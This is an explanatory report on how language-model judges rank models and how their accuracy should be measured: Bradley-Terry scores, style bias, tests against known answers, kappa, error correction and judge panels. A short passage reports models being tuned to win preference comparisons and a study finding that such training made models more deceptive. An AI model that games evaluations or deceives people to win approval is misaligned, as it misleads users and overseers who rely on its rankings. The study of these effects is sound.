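A judge that is too unreliable to check a single answer may still be useful for ranking models. A ranking combines thousands of verdicts, and wrong verdicts partly cancel out if they favour each model about equally often. Researchers can test this by ranking the same models twice on questions with known answers, once from pairwise verdicts and once by the share of questions each model answered correctly.

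### How verdicts become scores

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives each model *i* a strength θ(*i*). The probability that the judge prefers its answer to one from model *j* is

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + exp(θ(*j*) − θ(*i*))).

In log-odds, this is just θ(*i*) − θ(*j*). A program searches for the strengths that make the recorded verdicts most probable.

Suppose a judge compares three models, 100 times per pair. Model X beats Model Y 73 times, Y beats Model Z 73 times, and X beats Z 88 times. Strengths of 1 for X, 0 for Y and −1 for Z fit these results, because a difference of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Even if X and Z had never been compared, their results against Y would have implied the 88%, so evaluators don't have to compare every pair. Real results rarely fit this well. If X had beaten Z only 60 times, no three strengths would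 fit exactly. The best-fitting strengths would give a 61% chance for X against Y and for Y against Z, and 72% for X against Z.

Strengths of 101, 100 and 99 would give the same predictions, since these depend only on the differences between strengths. Leaderboards usually stretch the scale and centre it on a round number such as 1,000, which would give these models 1,174, 1,000 and 826 points. On that scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should beat it 64% of the time.

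### Adding terms for style, authorship and the judge

If a judge likes long answers, a model that writes long answers will get a higher strength than it deserves. Evaluators try to prevent this by adding a term to the log-odds:

θ(*i*) − θ(*j*) + *w* × (difference in style).

The program then estimates the weight *w* together with the strengths. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang did this in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* with four features: length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. They divide the difference in length by the combined length of the two answers, so 500 words against 520 counts as a difference of 0.02, while 20 against 40 counts as 0.33. If Y's answers are always twice as long as those of an equally good model, and *w* is 0.6 (an invented figure), the extra length adds 0.2 to Y's log-odds of winning, so Y wins 55% of the time.

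After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time in the Chatbot Arena ranking, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), the site has shown the adjusted ranking by default since May 2025. Its creators warned that an answer may be longer because it includes useful reasoning, in which case the adjustment removes credit for some real quality.

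The formula can account for authorship in the same way, with a term for whether a model belongs to the judge's family. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, instead multiply the difference in strength by a number for each judge, which is close to 0 if the judge picks almost at random. They show that treating unequal judges as equal can make a ranking "more confidently wrong", because extra verdicts narrow the margin of error around a biased score. However, each judge's number measures how sharply it separates models along the ranking that all the verdicts jointly produce, not how often it is correct, so judges that all favour long answers could all get high numbers.

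### Five benchmarks with known answers

Remeli and Hardt ran the most direct test of whether rankings built from pairwise verdicts follow accuracy. They took five benchmarks and removed the options from the multiple-choice questions, so that the models had to write out their answers. They then gave a judge a question and two of these answers, without telling it the correct answer, and the judge chose the one it was more confident was correct. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the verdicts and compared the resulting ranking with a ranking by accuracy.

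The distance between two rankings is the share of model pairs whose order differs between them. It is 0% for identical rankings and averages 50% for a random order. The table shows the results for the main judge, gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI.

| Benchmark | Questions | Models | Verdicts (approx.) | Model pairs out of order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 492 | 12 | 30,000 | 4 of 66 (6%) |
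| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,318 | 27 | 100,000 | 26 of 351 (7%) |
| Big-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 4,583 | 13 | 115,000 | 6 of 78 (8%) |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 126 | 10 | 5,000 | 4 of 45 (9%) |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 500 | 11 | 10,000 | 11 of 55 (20%) |

On the first four benchmarks, the two rankings nearly match. The agreement was just as good for GSM8K and Big-Bench Hard, where the researchers collected only about a fifth to a third of the possible comparisons. The true agreement may be slightly higher, because the accuracy figures for the multiple-choice benchmarks come from the original versions with options, and some models may do relatively better in one format than in the other.

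SimpleQA is the benchmark closest to the highway question, and also the hardest: the judge itself answered only 4.9% of the questions correctly. When the judge checked answers one at a time and the researchers ranked the models by how many answers it accepted, 38.2% of the model pairs were out of order, almost twice as many as with pairwise judging. On the other four benchmarks, the same judge did slightly better when it checked answers one at a time, with 4% to 7% of pairs out of order. Pairwise judging also took two to five times as many calls.

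Four other judges ranked the same models on SimpleQA:

| Judge | Its own accuracy on SimpleQA (%) | Model pairs out of order, pairwise judging (%) | Model pairs out of order, single-answer checking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-4 | 4.5 | 42 | 74 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.9 | 20 | 38 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.8 | 15 | 17 |
| gemma-3-27b-it | 9.6 | 38 | 16 |
| o3 | 59.3 | 9 | 2 |

Three of the four weak judges ranked the models better by comparing answers than by checking them one at a time. But with only 11 models, a random order would quite often match the accuracy ranking as closely as phi-4's ranking (42%) or gemma's (38%) did. So only the results for the two gpt-oss models show that a judge can usefully rank models on questions it can rarely answer.

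Refusals also affected the single-answer figures. SimpleQA lets a model decline to answer, and the accuracy ranking counts only attempted questions. Phi-4 labelled 77% of the refusals as incorrect, which pushed cautious models such as Claude down and nearly reversed Phi-4's ranking. The researchers had removed every pair with a refusal from the pairwise test, so some of the advantage of pairwise judging on this benchmark may come from easier material.

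Gemma-3-27b-it's better result at single-answer checking had little to do with skill. It accepted 91% of the attempted answers, although even the most accurate model was right on only about 54% of the questions it attempted. It marked as incorrect 8% to 22% of the answers from the three least accurate models, and 1% to 2% of those from the three most accurate. This difference was enough to put most models in the right order, but a user who relied on Gemma's individual verdicts would have accepted hundreds of false answers.

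### How a judge that rarely knows the answer can rank models

Suppose that Model X answers a share *p*(X) of the questions correctly and Model Y a share *p*(Y). A judge picks the correct answer in a share *a* of the mixed pairs, whichever model wrote it, and tosses a coin on same-status pairs. The share of pairs in which only X is right exceeds the share in which only Y is right by exactly *p*(X) − *p*(Y), so X's expected win rate is

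1/2 + (2*a* − 1)(*p*(X) − *p*(Y))/2.

This is above one half whenever X is more accurate and *a* is above 50%. A judge that can answer few of the questions itself may still be good enough, because it only has to pick the correct answer from two candidates slightly more often than chance, which is usually easier than answering.

A weak judge needs many more verdicts, though. Suppose X is right on 70% of the questions and Y on 60%. A judge with 95% accuracy on mixed pairs (one answer right, one wrong) gives X 54.5% of the wins, and that lead is twice its standard error after about 500 comparisons. A judge with 60% accuracy gives X only 51% of the wins, and it takes 10,000 comparisons to reach the same certainty.

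More verdicts cannot correct errors that favour one model. If the two models' mistakes are independent, both answers are right or both are wrong in 54% of pairs. If a judge with 60% accuracy prefers Y's style and picks Y in 53% of those pairs, X wins only 49.4% of all comparisons. Y then ranks first, and more comparisons only make this wrong order look more certain. If the judge prefers X's style by the same margin, X wins 52.6% of all comparisons, and the bias makes the correct ranking clearer. A weak judge can therefore rank models well if the answers that look better to it tend to come from the more accurate model.

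How much wrong verdicts harm a ranking also depends on which models are being compared. Brocai and Becker explain that reversing a single verdict changes the fit of a Bradley-Terry model by an amount equal to the difference in strength between the two competitors, so reversals between nearly equal models do little harm. They simulated judges that all agreed with human verdicts on exactly 60% of the pairs but made their mistakes on different pairs. The rankings got much worse as the mistakes moved to pairs that were far apart in strength.

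### Same-status pairs and the repeated-text experiment

About 58% of the comparisons that Remeli and Hardt collected were same-status pairs, though elsewhere they put mixed pairs at 26% to 37% of the total, which would make the same-status share higher. If judges decided same-status pairs by taste alone, and taste had nothing to do with accuracy, those verdicts would only add noise.

The model that was more accurate overall tended to win even when both answers were right or both were wrong. When the researchers ranked the models from these same-status pairs alone, an average of only 16% of model pairs were out of order. Mixed pairs were still better evidence where there were enough of them. Using only mixed pairs reduced the share of model pairs out of order from 7.4% to 3.4% on GSM8K and from 7.7% to 3.8% on Big-Bench Hard.

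A fault that the researchers call echo helped judges on same-status pairs. Some models keep writing after their final answer, either repeating it or inventing new questions and answering those too. On Big-Bench Hard, a language model found echo in 65% of the answers. The rate ranged from zero for GPT-4o to 98% for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. A judge that penalizes repetition will therefore tend to rank weak models low, even when their answers are correct.

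The researchers tested whether echo changes verdicts or merely accompanies bad answers, using 500 pairs in which neither answer had the fault. They made two altered versions of each pair, one with the question and answer repeated three times after answer A and the other with the same repetition after answer B. OpenAI's o3 then judged all three versions. It picked A in 65% of the original pairs, in 29% when A had the repeated text, and in 81% when B had it. The repetition added nothing false to either answer, but the rate at which o3 picked A differed by 52 percentage points between the two altered versions.

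On 108 mixed pairs, the same change moved the result by only 7 points, which could easily be chance. Remeli and Hardt conclude that the judge relies on correctness when one answer is objectively right. The result fits their conclusion, but with so few pairs the true effect could be as large as 21 points. The judge, o3, is also a strong reasoning model, and one that cannot tell which answer is correct might be swayed by repetition on mixed pairs too, just as weaker judges were swayed by an elaborate style.

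Echo is useful for ranking only if some of the competing models have the fault. Among models that all stop cleanly, judges would have to rely on something else, which might not correlate with accuracy.

### What the rankings cannot show

Bradley-Terry scores are relative, and the formula for X's win rate contains only the difference between the two accuracies. Three models that are right on 90%, 80% and 70% of the questions therefore get the same scores as three that are right on 30%, 20% and 10%. The verdicts can show which model is the most factual of the group, but not whether any is factual enough to use. On SimpleQA, the most accurate model in the ranking got almost half of its attempted questions wrong.

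The scores also don't reflect how serious an error is, because every loss counts the same. In *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, Levtsov and Ustalov (2025) added long random strings to 5% of the texts that some models had written. Those models fell to near the bottom when ranked by two standard measures of distance from the correct text, but the Bradley-Terry ranking barely changed. The pairwise verdicts came from comparing each text with a correct one, so a better judge would not solve this problem.

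Remeli and Hardt also made the ranking task easier by removing models until no two were within one percentage point of each other in accuracy. This removed 13% to 29% of the candidates, depending on the benchmark. On GSM8K, where it removed the most, they repeated the analysis with those models included, which raised the number of models from 27 to 41. The share of pairs out of order rose only from about 7% to 9%. But their models ranged from very small ones to leading ones. Choosing between the top three models is harder, and a low overall error rate doesn't show that those three are in the right order.

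All five benchmarks have short, definite answers, and Remeli and Hardt limit their conclusion to this "verifiable setting". Evidence from open-ended work is less encouraging, although it compares judges with people rather than with correct answers. In *DSArena* (2026), three current judges and human users compared 500 pairs of data-analysis reports. The judges' rankings of 12 models correlated with the users' ranking at only 0.46 to 0.64. In 37 cases, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. They chose the more correct report in 68% to 78% of these cases, and the users chose it in 41%. Because the judges themselves had decided which report was more correct, this doesn't prove that their rankings are closer to the truth, but it suggests that agreement with human voters is a poor substitute for accuracy.

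Rankings built from human votes match rankings by measured ability to some extent. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site similar to Chatbot Arena. For the 32 models that had also taken GPQA Diamond, the ranking by votes correlated at 0.75 with the ranking by score. Adjusting the votes for formatting lowered the correlation to 0.74, and adjusting for length and language as well lowered it to 0.66. The adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places, but there is no sign that it brought the ranking closer to measured ability.

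None of the models in Remeli and Hardt's study had been trained to win these comparisons, and the researchers say they did not test what would happen if one had. Developers have a reason to train models this way. In April 2025, The Decoder (2025) reported, the operators of Chatbot Arena said that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 customised for human preference, whose answers were longer and more heavily formatted. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) found that training models to win over customers, voters or social media users made them more deceptive, even when instructed to remain truthful. The rankings depend on a link between looking better and being correct, which such training could break.

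### Can verdicts alone separate quality from presentation?

In July 2026, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, proved that a common way of correcting for style cannot work from the verdicts alone. They consider a judge that ranks individual answers, each with its own quality θ and a fixed feature *x*, such as 1 for elaborate wording and 0 for plain. The log-odds that the judge prefers answer *i* to answer *j* are

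θ(*i*) − θ(*j*) + *c*(*x*(*i*) − *x*(*j*)),

where *c* is the judge's preference for elaborate wording. Suppose an elaborate answer beats a plain one with log-odds of 1. The two answers may be equally good, with the wording worth 1, or the wording may be worth nothing and the elaborate answer better by 1. In general, adding any number δ to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtracting δ from *c* leaves all the predictions unchanged.

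More data does not help tell the two explanations apart, because every possible verdict fits both equally well. Tests on 48 sets of real verdicts, the largest with 6,320 comparisons, confirmed this. A program that reports a value for *c* gets it from an added assumption, usually that quality and presentation are unrelated. Position bias, by contrast, can be detected by showing the judge the same two answers in both orders.

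The same idea works for style. If the evaluator writes a plain and an elaborate version of each answer, the two versions have the same quality, so any preference between them must come from the wording. Correct labels for some of the pairs also supply the missing information.

The assumption can make a large difference to factual rankings. One experiment used 30 short texts about the Moon, assembled from true and false statements so that exactly five texts were entirely true. Half of the texts also had authoritative-sounding clauses that added no content. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, the ordinary Bradley-Terry model put only half of the fully true texts in its top five. Correcting for elaboration raised this to 82%, because the wording was unrelated to quality. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found all five without any correction. On a collection of news summaries where people gave higher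 marks to longer texts, the same kind of correction reduced the share of top summaries found from 52% to 43%.

This result is compatible with Remeli and Hardt's. They had the correct answers, so they could check that the rankings followed accuracy, and on their benchmarks the better-looking answers tended to come from the more accurate models. The proof implies that nobody could have established this from the verdicts alone.

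The proof also does not cover every correction in a ranking of models. A model writes many answers, some longer than its rival's and some shorter, so we can use the verdicts to measure how its win rate changes with length. But any relationship we find is only an association, because the model's longer answers may also be better.

The proof does apply to features that never vary within a model, such as membership of the judge's family. Remeli and Hardt report that correcting for self-preference hardly changed their rankings. But they fitted each judge's verdicts separately, so in each fit a model either always or never belonged to the judge's family. We therefore cannot tell from the verdicts whether an OpenAI model scored well with an OpenAI judge because of its answers or because of the family connection, and the small change in rankings is weak evidence that self-preference was small. Having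 judges from several families compare the same answers would provide the missing variation.

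## How should a pairwise accuracy figure be measured and reported?

Two evaluators can run the same judge on the same mixed pairs and publish different accuracy figures. One may count ties as errors, show each pair in both orders or let the judge reason before it answers, while the other does not. Most of these choices are defensible, but readers need to know which ones the evaluator made.

### A procedure for mixed pairs

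1. Write down the prompt, the judge's exact version and settings, and the rules for counting verdicts before running the test. Otherwise it is tempting to pick whichever rule gives the better figure afterwards. The date belongs in the record too, because verdicts from online models can drift. When Li and colleagues ran JEV on JudgeBench a second time, 7 of its 350 verdicts changed, although its accuracy moved by only one pair.
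2. Choose at random which answer comes first in each pair, then show every pair again with the answers swapped. Shuffling stops a judge from scoring well merely because the dataset lists correct answers first. Swapping gives the flip rate and the both-order accuracy.
3. Send at least a sample of the prompts three or more times without any change, and switch off caching, so that the service writes a new reply instead of returning a stored one. The repeats show how many of the flips are due to chance.
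4. State how ties, refusals and unreadable replies count, and how many of each there were. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Qwen3.6 27B gave no valid verdict on 174 of 5,172 items. With that share of failures, a score of 86% that counts them as errors becomes 89% if the evaluator leaves them out.
5. Treat all verdicts on the same question as one group when calculating the margin of error, because they are not independent evidence.
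6. Report accuracy by subject and difficulty as well as overall, because the overall figure depends on the mix of questions. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa of 21 judges on MT-Bench and the twentieth on JudgeBench in the tests by Norman and colleagues. Evaluators can grade difficulty by how many other judges get a pair wrong, or by whether the judge can solve the question without seeing the two answers.
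7. Have a person check some of the gold labels without seeing the verdicts. The sample should include randomly chosen pairs as well as those where the judge and the label disagree, since disagreements alone cannot reveal labels that share the judge's mistakes. If a check of 100 random labels finds no errors, up to about 3% of all the labels could still be wrong.

Unreadable replies can undermine a whole experiment. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had pairs of judges debate their verdicts for up to three rounds. Accuracy rose by as much as 32 points between the first round and the final verdict. But their program recorded every unreadable first reply as a vote for answer A, and kept the previous verdict whenever a later reply was unreadable. They did not log how often either happened, so they could not tell how much of the gain came from the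 debate.

### How large is the margin of error?

If a judge is right on a share *a* of *n* independent pairs, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*).

An accuracy of 90% measured on 350 pairs, the size of JudgeBench, has a margin of error of 3.1 points either way, so the judge's accuracy on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 87% to 93%. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs.

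Showing each of 350 pairs in both orders produces 700 verdicts, but the two verdicts on a pair are not independent. Suppose the judge is right in both orders on 85% of the pairs, right in one order on 10% and wrong in both on 5%. Its average accuracy is 90%. The margin of error is 2.2 percentage points if the verdicts are treated as independent, and 2.7 if each pair is treated as a unit.

Treating verdicts on the same question as independent causes a larger error when there are more verdicts per question. Li and colleagues collected 18 verdicts from each judge on each of 500 RM-Bench questions, or 9,000 per judge. If each question has *m* verdicts with a correlation of ρ between them, dividing the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ gives the equivalent number of independent verdicts. With an invented correlation of 0.3, the 9,000 verdicts would be equivalent to only about 1,475 independent ones. Li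 and colleagues did not need to estimate this correlation, because they drew 2,000 random samples of questions, kept all verdicts on a question together, and measured how much the results varied.

Comparing two judges on the same pairs is more precise than their separate margins of error suggest, because pairs that both get right or both get wrong don't show which is better. On JudgeBench, only GPT-6 was right on 60 of the 350 pairs, and only JEV was right on 9. The difference in accuracy is (60 − 9)/350, or 14.6 points, with a margin of about 4.4 points. Treating the two scores as if they came from different pairs would give a margin of 5.1 points.

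An evaluator might report an accuracy of 90.0% on 350 mixed pairs, averaged over both orders, with a margin of error of 2.7 points, a flip rate of 10% and a both-order accuracy of 85%. The report would also give the number of invalid replies and the scores for each subject. The margin of error covers only chance variation in which questions were in the test, not wrong labels or a judge's preference for a certain style.

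### What Cohen's kappa adds

Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for chance. If a judge matches the gold label on a share *a* of the items and would match it on a share *c* by chance, then

κ = (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The value of *c* depends on how often the judge and the labels use each verdict. Suppose the correct answer comes first in half of the pairs, and the judge picks the first answer in a share *q* of them. Chance agreement is then *q*/2 + (1 − *q*)/2, which is one half whatever *q* is, and the formula becomes

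κ = 2*a* − 1.

On balanced pairs with a forced choice, kappa is accuracy on a different scale (twice the accuracy minus one). An accuracy of 90% corresponds to a kappa of 0.80, and 75% to 0.50. The published results mostly follow this rule. For example, GPT-5.4 matched 94.0% of the shuffled RewardBench labels, which should give a kappa of 0.880, and Norman and colleagues report 0.879. If a judge recognises the correct answer in some pairs and guesses on the rest, kappa equals the share of pairs in which it recognises the answer.

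Kappa is more informative when one label is much more common than the other, as often happens in single-answer checking. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, tested judges on 4,530 answers to questions about solar-cell research, of which only 20.4% were correct. Without a reference answer, Claude Opus 5.5 judged 84.9% of the answers correctly. A judge that rejected every answer would have been right on 79.6%, so Opus's kappa was only 0.56.

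### Does 85% agreement mean a kappa of 0.48?

Norman and colleagues argue that raw agreement greatly exaggerates a judge's ability. Their main example is that a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa near 0.48. MT-Bench has three labels (first answer better, second answer better, or tie), and they put chance agreement at about one third. But their own formula then gives

(0.85 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33) = 0.78.

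For 85% agreement to give a kappa of 0.48, chance agreement would have to be 71%, which is only possible if one label is far more common than the others.

The likely explanation is that the two figures cover different pairs. The researchers' definition of raw agreement excludes every pair that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include those pairs. In an invented example, people compare 1,000 pairs, call 200 of them ties, and split the rest evenly between the first and second answers. A judge never declares a tie and agrees with people on 85% of the other 800 pairs. Including the ties lowers its agreement to 68%. Chance agreement is 40%, so its kappa over all 1,000 pairs is 0.47.

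The other two tests support this explanation. The gap between raw agreement and kappa should be *c*(1 − *a*)/(1 − *c*), and the table compares this with the average gap that Norman and colleagues measured for their 21 judges.

| Test | Average raw agreement (%) | Expected gap (points) | Published gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, two labels | 91 | 9 | 10 |
| JudgeBench, two labels | 79 | 21 | 24 |
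| MT-Bench, three labels | 83 | 8 | 39 |

The formula works well for the two tests whose labels contain no ties but fails badly for MT-Bench. In the 2023 results, GPT-4's agreement fell from 85% without ties to 66% with them, which gives a kappa of 0.49 if chance agreement is one third. This suggests that about half of the fall from 0.85 to 0.49 comes from including ties and the other half from correcting for chance.

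A kappa of 0.48 fairly describes how well judges and people agree on MT-Bench when a tie is one of the possible labels, but a judge with 85% accuracy on mixed pairs has a kappa of 0.70.

Ties can make an even larger difference in small samples. In *FinTradeBench* (2026), a test of financial reasoning, a person and an automatic judge compared 24 pairs of answers. They agreed on 17 pairs (71%) when ties counted, and on all 15 pairs where the person preferred one answer.

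### The five-step protocol of Norman and colleagues

Norman and colleagues turn their findings into a minimum set of checks for anyone who wants to use a language model as a judge:

1. Report Cohen's kappa, or a similar measure that corrects for chance, and treat it as the main figure.
2. Judge each pair in both orders, and report how far the share of wins for the first position is from one half.
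3. Repeat the test at least three times at temperature 0 with caching switched off.
4. Use at least two tests, one based on people's preferences and one based on correctness.
5. If test-retest reliability is above 0.95, confirm that the position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

The list is short enough to follow, and the requirement for two kinds of test would catch judges such as Llama 3.3 70B. The flip rate would be a safer measure of position bias for the second check. The last check is oddly narrow, because it would miss a judge with a reliability of 0.94 and a position bias of 0.19, although that judge's bias is just as serious. The list also omits a margin of error, a count of refusals and a check of the gold labels.

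### How a true 70% becomes an observed 62%

A judge's errors distort the win rates when evaluators use it to compare models. Suppose Model X has the correct answer in 70 of 100 mixed pairs, and the judge is right 80% of the time whichever model is correct. The judge picks X in 56 of the 70 pairs where X is right and in 6 of the 30 where X is wrong. X's observed win rate is therefore 62%, and its lead over the other model shrinks from 40 points to 24.

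The win-rate formula from the discussion of self-preference, *W* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*), gives the same result. Here *p* is X's true share, and *s* and *r* are the judge's accuracy when X is right and when the rival is right. An evaluator who knows *s* and *r* can solve the formula for *p*:

*p* = (*W* + *r* − 1)/(*s* + *r* − 1).

In the example, (0.62 + 0.80 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.80 − 1) recovers 0.70. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend this correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). Statisticians have used it for imperfect diagnostic tests since 1978. It also works for single-answer checking, with *s* as the share of correct answers the judge accepts and *r* as the share of wrong answers it rejects.

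A judge's estimate of the share of correct answers may be accurate only because its errors happen to cancel out. When Han and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 passages from the scientific literature, it accepted 20.8% of the answers, close to the 20.4% that were correct. But it rejected 33% of the correct answers and accepted 9% of the wrong ones. With the same error rates, it would have accepted only 44% of the answers in a set where 60% were correct.

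### What the correction costs

Evaluators have to estimate *s* and *r* from pairs that people have labelled, but those labels can also measure the win rate directly, sometimes more precisely. Suppose people label 200 randomly chosen pairs in the example, and the judge gives verdicts on a very large number of others. If the judge is 80% accurate, the formula from Lee and colleagues gives the corrected win rate a margin of error of about 9 points either way. The 200 human labels alone give a margin of about 6 points, so using the judge makes the estimate less precise. If the judge were 95% accurate, the corrected win rate would have a margin of about 3 points.

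Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge that is equally accurate in both directions must be right at least 85% of the time before the correction can beat the human labels alone. The required accuracy is higher when the true win rate is far from 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini met it on an easier test.

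More elaborate methods combine the human labels with the judge's verdicts, but they have a limit too. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, no correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. Judges of the newest models are often no more accurate than those models.

The correction removes the distortion when its assumptions hold. Lee and colleagues tested it on the win rates of six older models, using GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and human votes as the truth. They estimated the judge's error rates from a tenth of the votes and repeated this with 100 random splits. The average error fell for all six models, and the 95% ranges contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time. But these ranges were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

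### When the judge's errors depend on the model

The correction assumes that *s* and *r* are the same in the labelled sample as in the pairs the evaluator wants to correct. If the evaluator estimates them from one model's answers and applies them to another's, the assumption fails if the judge prefers either model's answers.

Han and colleagues found a large difference of this kind in a current judge. One of their six question-answering systems could query a database, while most of the others searched articles. Without a reference answer, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers from the database system but only 6% to 11% of those from the systems that searched text. The judge therefore estimated the database system's accuracy at 66.4%, when the true figure was 52.6%. Correcting this estimate with the judge's average error rates across all six systems would move it much further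 from the truth, to about 95%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, explains why the damage can be so great. The correction divides by *s* + *r* − 1, called Youden's *J*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. The correction therefore multiplies any mismatch between the models by 1/*J*, which is large when the judge is weak. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. Fiedler found a case in which applying one set of error rates to two models reversed their ranking, with a margin of error that seemed to rule out the correct ranking.

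The remedy is to label a separate sample for each model and publish each model's *J*. For pairwise win rates, the judge's error rates can also differ between opponents, so each match-up may need its own sample. With ten models, labelling 200 pairs for each of the 45 match-ups would take 9,000 human labels.

### A reference answer

A reference answer can improve a judge's individual verdicts, especially on questions the judge cannot solve, whereas correcting a total leaves them unchanged. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Free Labels* with 200 questions, most of them about business and finance. Six models answered the questions, and three analysts marked each answer using a solution that a person had written or corrected. This produced 604 pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer. The judges saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted a verdict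 that changed with the order as a tie.

The table shows kappa for three of the five judges. The last three columns cover only the questions that the judge itself answered wrongly.

| Judge | All: no reference | All: judge's own | All: human | Judge was wrong: no reference | Judge was wrong: judge's own | Judge was wrong: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
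| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.52 |

Letting a judge write its own reference answer helps overall because it helps on questions the judge can solve. When the judge's reference is wrong, kappa tends to fall, which an evaluator who looks only at the overall figure would miss.

Krumdick and colleagues also report that a weak judge with human references beats a strong one with its own, but their figures support this for single-answer checking and not for pairs. On single answers, Qwen 2.5 7B with human references scored 0.63 and GPT-4o with its own scored 0.52. On pairs, Qwen scored 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.64, although Qwen did beat GPT-4o when GPT-4o had no reference.

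Whether the reference is correct matters more than whether a person wrote it. In one comparison, kappa was 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers that people had confirmed were right, a difference that could be due to chance. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one. The researchers also found that 15 of the 40 reference answers for mathematics and reasoning in MT-Bench were wrong or inconsistent, including one that gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3.

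Stronger models still need reference answers. In the solar-cell study, many questions required a figure, such as a median, computed from a large number of papers, and a judge can't work that out from a few passages. Claude Opus 5.5's kappa rose from 0.56 to 0.98 when it was given the computed answer, but only to 0.58 when it was given relevant passages instead.

The main drawback is that each new business question and its solution took about an hour to write. Evaluators should also report scores obtained with references separately from those obtained without.

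### A panel of judges

A majority vote helps if the judges make different mistakes. If three judges were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, their majority vote would be right 89.6% of the time. If they always made the same mistakes, it would be right only 80% of the time.

Most real panels are closer to the second case. Yang and colleagues asked the same judge repeatedly, with enough randomness for its replies to vary, and measured the correlation between its errors. On LLMBar, a set of 419 difficult pairs, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. They modelled each pair as having its own probability of a correct verdict, which varies more between pairs when the correlation is higher. This model predicted the panels' accuracy with a typical error of less than a point, whereas predictions that assumed unrelated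 errors were off by 8 or 9 points.

Under the same model, a correlation of 0.3 would reduce the accuracy of the imaginary three-judge panel from 89.6% to 83.6%, and a correlation of 0.7 would reduce it to 80.5%. At a correlation of 0.7, adding the second and third judges would raise accuracy by half a percentage point over a single judge, at three times the cost.

The mixed-model panels that Yang and colleagues tested also did worse than they would have if their members' errors were unrelated. JEV and GPT-6 come from different companies and work in different ways, yet both were wrong on 15 JudgeBench pairs, when unrelated errors would have produced about five. Evaluators who use a panel should report its best member's accuracy and the correlation between its members' errors, because the number of judges alone shows little.

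### Passing uncertain verdicts to a stronger judge

A cheap judge can decide the easy pairs and leave the rest to an expensive one. Li and colleagues tested this with JEV, which cost about $0.04 per 1,000 verdicts, and GPT-6, which cost about $12. JEV judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged its probabilities. If the more likely answer had a probability of at least 0.9, they accepted it. Otherwise they sent the pair to GPT-6 without JEV's verdict. They had chosen the threshold using 96 other pairs, picking the one that sent the fewest pairs to GPT-6 while keeping accuracy within two points of GPT-6's own.

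| Pairs | Number | JEV alone (%) | GPT-6 alone (%) | Combined (%) | Passed to GPT-6 (%) | Cost relative to GPT-6 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 1,340 | 92.8 | 92.4 | 93.7 | 25 | 27 |
| JudgeBench | 270 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 92.2 | 65 | 67 |
| Both | 1,610 | 90.9 | 92.5 | 93.4 | 31 | 41 |

Overall, the combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 (95% range 0.2 to 1.7) at 41% of its cost. It can beat the stronger judge because JEV gets some pairs right that GPT-6 gets wrong. But all of the gain comes from RewardBench, which makes up 83% of the pairs, and some of it may come from label errors. A person who checked RewardBench pairs on which the two judges disagreed sided with GPT-6 on 17 and with JEV on 5, and was undecided on 7, although the original labels had favoured neither judge.

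The threshold doesn't transfer reliably to other questions or other judges. With GPT-5.6 as the stronger judge, the same method gave a threshold of 0.7, and the combination scored 4.8 points lower on JudgeBench than GPT-5.6 alone. Only 32 of the 96 pairs used to set the threshold came from JudgeBench.

Li and colleagues therefore recommend using about 100 labelled pairs from the intended task and a stricter rule that requires even a pessimistic estimate of the accuracy loss to stay within two points. In their simulations, this cut the risk of a larger loss from about 45% to about 5%. When they tested the rule on 570 new pairs, the combination matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2%, but it passed 74% of the pairs on to GPT-6 and saved only a quarter of the cost.

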